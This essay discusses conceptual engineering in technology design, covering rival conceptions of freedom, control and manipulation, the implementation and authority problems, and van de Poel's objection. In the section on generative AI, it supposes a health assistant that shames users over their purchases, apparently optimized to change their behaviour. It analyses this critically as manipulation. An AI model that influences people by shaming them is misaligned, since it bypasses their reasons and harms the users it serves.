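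The final step, from non-domination to decentralization, is the easiest to question. A blockchain can make it hard for one company to rewrite the record, but someone still writes the software, someone runs the app through which most people read their feed, and a few participants may own most of the computers. On a network of many small servers, an administrator may be able to remove a user for no reason. The user can move to another server, which is an improvement as long as her friends can still reach her. One company could also run the whole network without dominating anyone if users had enforceable rights, an independent appeal against deletions and a way to take their contacts elsewhere. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven describe this sort of freedom as having certain rights and privileges, and they call decentralization only one way of translating it.

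Olivero (2023), in *Which Method for Engineering Concepts and Technologies?*, suggests asking Thomasson's questions about technologies as well as concepts. For deepfakes, she asks what function they have, what function we want them to have, and how engineers could change them accordingly. A team that asked the same questions about a central server would notice that it lets someone remove spam and threats. Without that protection, some users might escape the company's power but fall under the power of other users.

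### Which functions count?

If a concept's function is roughly what it allows people to do, most concepts have many functions, some of them bad. In *Conceptual Engineering*, Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024) try to say which of these functions a conceptual engineer should care about.

Philosophers had mostly used two notions of function. A thing's *etiological* function is the effect that explains why it exists or persists, and its *system* function is what it contributes to a larger system. Köhler and Veluwenkamp object that neither gives anyone a reason to use a concept. For example, a concept might have survived because it helped one group dominate another, which is hardly a reason to keep it. Queloz had instead proposed *concern-relative* functions, which are effects that serve needs, interests or aims that the concept's users have and would endorse on reflection. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply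 that some people's concerns are bad and would stay bad however long those people reflected.

They propose *normative* functions. A concept has the normative function of producing an effect if using the concept produces that effect in the relevant circumstances and the effect gives people a good reason to have the concept. Engineers should focus on the most important normative function, the one that provides the strongest reasons. If several functions are equally important, engineers may need several versions of the concept, or one that serves all the functions equally well.

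Köhler and Veluwenkamp change the 2023 method in two ways. First, they allow engineers to start by asking what important things a concept could do, which makes it less important to find out what it does now. Second, they say that the main function should guide the work but cannot settle every choice. If a kitchen knife is for cutting food, its designer has a reason to make it as sharp as possible, but she also has to consider safety and avoid toxic materials. Similarly, the best conception overall may not be the one that serves the main function best.

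The nonprofit would now have to ask what people have most reason to want the concept of freedom to do, rather than just assume its function. That is a better question, but people who disagree about freedom will probably disagree about the answer too. Köhler and Veluwenkamp assume that people can generally discover and weigh such reasons through the ordinary methods of moral inquiry.

In *Conceptual affordances*, Marchiori (2025) thinks that conceptual engineers take too narrow a view if they consider only a concept's functions. She borrows the term "affordance" from psychology and design, where it means an action that an object makes possible for a particular user in a particular setting. A chair lets people sit, and it lets someone who can climb onto it reach a shelf. Conceptual affordances are the actions, uses and thoughts that a concept enables or constrains for a given user and context.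 For example, the concept of a disorder leads people in a clinic to think of diagnosis and treatment, but elsewhere it may lead them to think of deviance and to exclude someone.

Marchiori doesn't want affordances to replace functions, because people can use a concept in so many ways that a list of them would give an engineer little direction. But affordances can help her anticipate side effects or choose between otherwise equal concepts. For example, "fake news" and "disinformation" both refer to the spread of false information, but Marchiori suggests that the first may encourage distrust and polarization, while the second may make it easier to assign blame and to regulate. This is plausible, but it is partly a claim about how people behave, so a team would have to observe them to be sure. Comparing affordances might also help with freedom. A harasser can appeal to freedom from obstacles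 when he demands that moderators leave his posts alone, but the person he is harassing may find this version of freedom much less useful.

### Manipulation by generative AI

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) applies the argument about rival conceptions to current AI. He imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Whether this is manipulation, and how to remedy it, depends on which conception of manipulation is right.

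Suppose the designers think of manipulation as hidden influence. They could add a notice explaining that the assistant uses purchase records and emotional language to change people's habits. The influence would no longer be hidden, but the assistant would go on shaming people. Klenk warns that with a bad conception, designers end up solving a "faux problem". He considers four common ways of identifying manipulation and finds difficulties with each:

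| Manipulation is | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | It leaves out subscriptions that are deliberately tiresome to cancel, although customers know what is going on |
| Influence that bypasses rational deliberation | It leaves out some peer pressure and charm, but includes taking a credible person's word for something |
| Any one of several things, such as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure | It may include too much, and each kind needs a different remedy |
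| Influence that someone intends as a trick | It leaves out software that arrives at manipulative designs without anyone intending it |

An example of the last difficulty is software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells more. The owner may never have intended to trick anyone.

Klenk prefers an "indifference" criterion. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. The designers of the health assistant would then have to examine why it produces the sentence about shame. If they had trained it to write whatever makes people order fewer burgers, it would count as manipulative even with a notice attached. Filtering only for certain words would not be enough, since the same sentence can be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation.

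The indifference criterion may also be too broad. Klenk says that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation. But a candidate who wears a suit because suits impress interviewers seems to have chosen it for its effect rather than to reveal reasons.

Klenk's article supports the claim that different conceptions lead to different requirements, but it doesn't test the three-phase method, because he doesn't start from the function of the concept. He distinguishes two criteria for choosing a conception of manipulation. The narrow one is whether it captures all and only the cases of manipulation, and the broad one also considers its moral and practical effects. For example, he worries that defining manipulation as hidden influence encourages people to train victims to spot it when they should be regulating the manipulators. He regards Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's proposal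 as tentative, doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to choose a conception, and leaves open how far the broad considerations should outweigh the narrow one.

A team that followed the three phases would start by asking what people use the word "manipulation" for. Perhaps they use it to mark influence they are entitled to resent, in which case Fricker's work on blame would be a good model.

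## Do designers change what ethical words mean, and who may decide?

If the makers of a health assistant settle on one conception of manipulation, their choice will shape the assistant. It may or may not change what anybody else means by "manipulation". Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The conception that a team chooses shapes the product.
- By building the product, the team puts that conception to use in one setting.
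- By doing so, the team changes what the word means in general.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven argue for the claim about the product, and Klenk cites them for that claim. They come close to the claim about use in one setting when they write that designers must decide which conception to "embed in our technologies". But they don't discuss what happens to the conception once people use the product. The definition they take from Chalmers includes putting concepts into use, yet none of their three phases involves getting anyone outside the team to adopt a conception.

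Still, their account of meaning could support the other two claims, since they hold that words get their meaning from patterns of use. Suppose a carmaker fits a dashboard light that reads "driver in control" whenever the driver's hands are on the wheel. Drivers start to say they were in control because the light was on, and insurers begin to talk the same way. If use determines meaning, "control" may now mean something new among these people. If they also used the word this way for trains and factory machines, and others copied them, its general meaning might begin to shift too.

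Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven do not draw this conclusion, and their account is not enough to support it. They describe an inference as something a speaker *ought* to accept, so the drivers might be making a mistake that the carmaker taught them. They also leave open whether a speaker's own commitments settle what she means, or whether society decides which commitments are correct. Their argument about requirements does not depend on the answer, but this conclusion does. If a speaker's own commitments settle it, a single driver who reasons in the new way may already mean something new by "control". If society decides, the carmaker has not changed the word's meaning until other people treat the new inferences as correct.

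A product can also embody a conception without changing its users' vocabulary. The developers of the nonprofit's decentralized network would use "freedom" to mean non-domination in their documents and tests, but a user who moved her account to another server might never use the word.

Van den Hoven's earlier work gives some support to the claim about use in one setting. He held that information technology partly constitutes the practices people use it for. If so, the designers' idea of friendship is part of what people are doing when they add a friend on a social network. It doesn't follow that "friend" has changed meaning everywhere. Most people can tell a friend from an online contact, and they say "Facebook friend" when they need to distinguish the two.

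### The implementation problem

Anyone who hopes to change the general meaning of a word faces the implementation problem, the difficulty of getting people to adopt an engineered concept. Cappelen thinks the problem is severe because the processes that change meanings are largely hidden and nobody controls them. A philosopher who published a better definition of "freedom" would have no way to make millions of English speakers follow it. Landes (2025), in *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical*, agrees that conceptual engineers have struggled to spread their concepts, but thinks they would do much better if they used empirical research.

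Another response is to introduce a new concept only in a specific context, rather than in the whole language. As van de Poel reports, Veluwenkamp offers engineering design as one such context in *Impactful Conceptual Engineering*. A manufacturer of self-driving cars, for example, could design for meaningful human control without persuading everyone else to use "control" in that way.

This looks like a good answer for some purposes. A design team is small, its members need to agree on their terms anyway, and a manager can ask them to follow a glossary. The car will then brake for a cyclist regardless of what its owner means by "control".

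But Veluwenkamp gives the concept of control two functions on the road, and a manufacturer can't serve both equally well by itself. It can do a lot to reduce risk but has much less influence over who gets blamed after a crash, because police, insurers and courts decide that. If they still think control means being able to intervene, they may blame the person in the driver's seat, even if the engineers carefully arranged for someone else to answer for the system. For the concept to serve this second function, at least some people outside the design team have to adopt it.

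Landes distinguishes between a word, the psychological states people associate with it, and the things in the world they associate with it. Designers mostly change the things, and whether people's ideas and words change as a result is an empirical question. A researcher could, for example, describe several crashes to drivers and ask who was responsible, then ask again after they had owned the car for a year. Van de Poel similarly suggests that conceptual engineers should try out a new concept, check whether it serves its function better, and adjust it if necessary.

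### Repairing concepts after technology disrupts them

Technologies sometimes unsettle concepts without anyone intending it. Hopster and Löhr mention claims that artificial wombs will challenge the concept of a mother, and sex robots the concept of consent. They call such effects conceptual disruption. Sometimes a technology produces something people have no suitable concept for. In other cases two concepts overlap, as when an AI system seems to be both an agent and an object, and people no longer know which social and legal norms apply to it.

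Hopster and Löhr call the usual response "adaptation" because people are trying to keep their concepts working, whereas most accounts of conceptual engineering assume that the aim is to improve them. Their historical example is brain death, a concept that doctors needed only once ventilators could keep patients breathing without significant brain activity. The new concept improved on the confusion that ventilators had caused, but not on the situation before ventilators existed.

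Hopster and Löhr count the 2023 paper among the cases that do not fully fit the usual picture of improvement. That is plausible for control, because autonomous machines make it harder to say who is responsible, and a new conception might restore something people could do before. It is less plausible for some of the paper's other examples. Haslanger wanted concepts of race and gender to work better than they had before. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven also cite the recent preference in the Netherlands for speaking of "enslaved" people instead of "slaves", which is an attempt to speak better about history and has little to do with new technology. Their method seems to cover both restoring what a concept used to do and improving on it.

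Repairing a concept takes some authority, as reforming one does. Even an engineer who only wants to give people back what they had must choose which function to restore. Someone who asks whether an AI system is an agent may want to know whom to sue, or whether the system deserves moral consideration, and one answer may not suit both purposes. Van de Poel notes that computer scientists and moral philosophers mean quite different things by "agency". He suggests that it might be clearer to use "artificial agency" for machines, or even a name without the word "agency".

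### Van de Poel's objection

Van de Poel thinks people can design specific concepts but not generic ones. *Specific* concepts serve a fairly definite function in a particular practice, and experts have often introduced them for that purpose. Examples include meaningful human control and closed-loop control, which engineers use to describe a system that adjusts itself in response to its own results, as a thermostat does. *Generic* concepts, such as control, freedom and responsibility, occur in many practices and serve many functions. For example, political theorists use the idea of control to evaluate democratic institutions, while Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment in her list of basic human capabilities.

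The difference is one of degree. "Democratic control" is more specific than "control", but less specific than "democratic electoral control".

One could conclude that people should replace generic concepts with a set of specific ones. Van de Poel disagrees, because generic concepts let people deal with situations they have never met before and help them see connections between different practices. But he gives four reasons why conceptual engineers cannot, or should not, redesign them:

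1. Generic concepts have no well-defined function against which to judge a new version. A conception of control that works for thermostats may be useless for judging a parliament.
2. Engineers can't change them in isolation. A new concept of control would also affect what people infer about responsibility, autonomy and democracy.
3. Engineers don't control what they mean. People use them in too many settings, and much of their meaning is tacit.
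4. It is unclear who has the authority to change them. People disagree about such concepts, often for political reasons, and an engineer who settles the matter may be suppressing a legitimate disagreement.

Van de Poel grants that someone could still propose a new general concept of freedom, but he thinks the proposal would probably fail, because designers need to isolate what they are designing and have some control over the result. Even if it succeeded, it would be hard to justify, because the concept has no agreed function to appeal to and nobody has a clear right to decide for everyone else.

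Van de Poel uses brain death to show how a specific concept can succeed where a generic one would not. In 1957, anesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII whether an unconscious patient on a ventilator was dead, and he referred the question back to the medical profession. A committee at Harvard later proposed the concept of brain death, which helped doctors decide how to treat such patients and when they could take organs for transplants. Van de Poel thinks the committee succeeded because its report gave no worked-out account of life or death in general. People who took the report to redefine death itself were less enthusiastic, but the medical concept spread quickly.

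Samuela Marchiori and Kevin Scharp think instead that the first step in this history was a change in the meaning of "death". Van de Poel replies that any such change was an unintended consequence and affected the medical concept of death more than the general one.

But the committee can't have separated brain death from death completely. As van de Poel says, people considered it immoral and illegal to take organs from living patients. A surgeon could therefore rely on the new concept only if a brain-dead patient also counted as dead, at least for medical and legal purposes. Meaningful human control is similarly linked to responsibility, since the concept would be much less useful if nobody used it to judge whom to hold responsible. Van de Poel allows for such links by treating the surrounding concepts as fixed constraints on the design, much as someone designing an electrical device takes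 the power grid for granted.

He also accepts that generic concepts change and that people can try to change them. He compares trying to change them to intervening in a transportation system, which already exists and which no single designer controls, rather than to designing a car. He thinks Haslanger's work on gender makes more sense as this kind of intervention. If she was trying to give everyone a new definition of "woman", she has failed. But if she was trying to jolt people into noticing injustice, as one of Pinder's interpretations has it, her definitions may have been useful even if hardly anyone adopts them.

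### Does the objection apply to the 2023 paper?

Van de Poel's objection mostly doesn't apply to Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven. They choose a conception for a particular kind of product and judge it by its function there, without asking people to change how they speak elsewhere. Van de Poel lists freedom as non-domination among his specific concepts, along with meaningful human control, so he presumably agrees that people can design it. His objection would apply much more strongly to a general revision of the concept of freedom, and he cites the 2022 paper by Veluwenkamp and colleagues as discussing one.

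Even so, van de Poel's objection is a problem for the social network example. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven assume that the word "freedom" marks a desirable relation to the powerful. If this is a claim about freedom in general, it gives a generic concept a single function, which van de Poel says it doesn't have. They could restrict the claim to social networks, but then they could not establish it by studying how people ordinarily use the word "free". They would have to argue that the concept *should* have this function on a network.

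It is also doubtful that freedom as non-domination is a specific concept in van de Poel's sense. He says that specific concepts can usually exist side by side, while rival conceptions of one concept often contradict each other. Freedom as non-domination looks very similar to his example of a conception, Rawls's "justice as fairness", because its supporters generally offer it as a better account of political freedom than non-interference.

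This affects what the nonprofit can tell its users. If non-domination is a specific concept, the team can say it designed the network to prevent domination and leave open what freedom is. If non-domination is a rival conception of freedom, the team is telling a user who wants non-interference that her idea of freedom is wrong, at least for this network, and she may want to know why she should accept that.

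### The authority problem

Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why people should recognize the authority of a concept because a conceptual engineer recommends it. He argues that greater precision or consistency isn't generally enough. Those are good reasons to adopt a concept where people already want them, but the user who asked for non-interference may want neither. Queloz thinks engineers have to look instead at what concepts do for people. On Köhler and Veluwenkamp's account of normative functions, the new concept's effects might give the user good reason to accept it.

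This may explain why the user should accept the concept, but not why the company may impose it on her. A doctor can be right about the best treatment and still need the patient's consent. A defender of the 2023 method could therefore say that it only ranks conceptions, and that a separate procedure should determine who chooses.

That seems right, but a design team has to deal with both questions before it ships anything. A definition of freedom built into a platform's moderation rules is harder to ignore than a philosopher's, because the rules apply to people whether or not they accept the definition. Engineering design is a promising answer to the implementation problem because so few people have to agree, but that also makes the authority problem worse.

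Van de Poel thinks that specific concepts are less of a problem, because they have a clear function and the professionals who develop them have some standing to do it, as when the International Astronomical Union made its decision about the word "planet". Car engineers may be in a similar position when they define control for a braking system. A large social network is a harder case, because its "specific context" may include much of a country's political debate, and a software engineer has no special standing to say what freedom requires there. A company of that size may also have more influence over how people use a word than most conceptual engineers do, in which case its users couldn't rely on the implementation problem to protect them.

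Van de Poel cites a dispute about liberty between the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin proposed a concept of liberty that would reduce its conflict with justice. Williams objected that this hid a real political disagreement. A platform could do something similar by defining freedom so that removing an abusive post never limits anyone's freedom. The removal may well be justified, but the person who wrote the post could reasonably say that he has lost some freedom, and that the platform should defend that loss instead of using a definition to deny it.

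Designers may also try to change how users think without telling them. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, describes conceptual engineers who shape other people's concepts to improve their patterns of inference and attention. Some do this without consulting those people, relying on assumptions about how they think instead of openly persuading or informing them. Kitsik calls this a form of paternalism. A platform would come close to it if it quietly replaced the label "fake news" with "disinformation" because its staff expected users to reason better about the second term. Users would have had no chance to object, even if the staff were right about the effect.

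In *The New Philosopher-Kings*, Smyth points out that conceptual engineers work under real social and material constraints, and asks how they should proceed given them. In a company, those constraints include the company's interests. A team may sincerely believe it has found the best conception of freedom, but if that conception is also the cheapest to build, the team has reason to recheck its argument.

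It might help to make some concepts harder to change. Queloz and Bieber (2022), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that we can regulate how much control anyone has over conceptual change. In some fields, people need a shared technical vocabulary badly enough to justify giving an institution the power to enforce it. In others, there are liberal and democratic reasons to make conceptual engineering difficult by default. Defining control in a vehicle safety standard probably falls under the first kind of field, but defining freedom for a social network seems much closer to the second.

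Van de Poel also does not want governments to redesign generic concepts. He thinks this would be undesirable in a liberal democracy and ultimately authoritarian, even though a government may have a better democratic mandate than a company or a philosopher.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven say that choosing concepts has become a central problem for engineering and is not simply a matter for politicians or regulators. They do not say who on a project should have the final word. In their example, stakeholders ask for freedom and the designers decide what that means. The team could instead describe the options concretely and let the stakeholders decide, for instance by asking whether they care more about having fewer rules or about preventing any one company from deleting an account. It could also avoid the word "freedom" in public and say that no single company can delete an account. Users would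 then know what the network offers and could still disagree about whether it makes them free.
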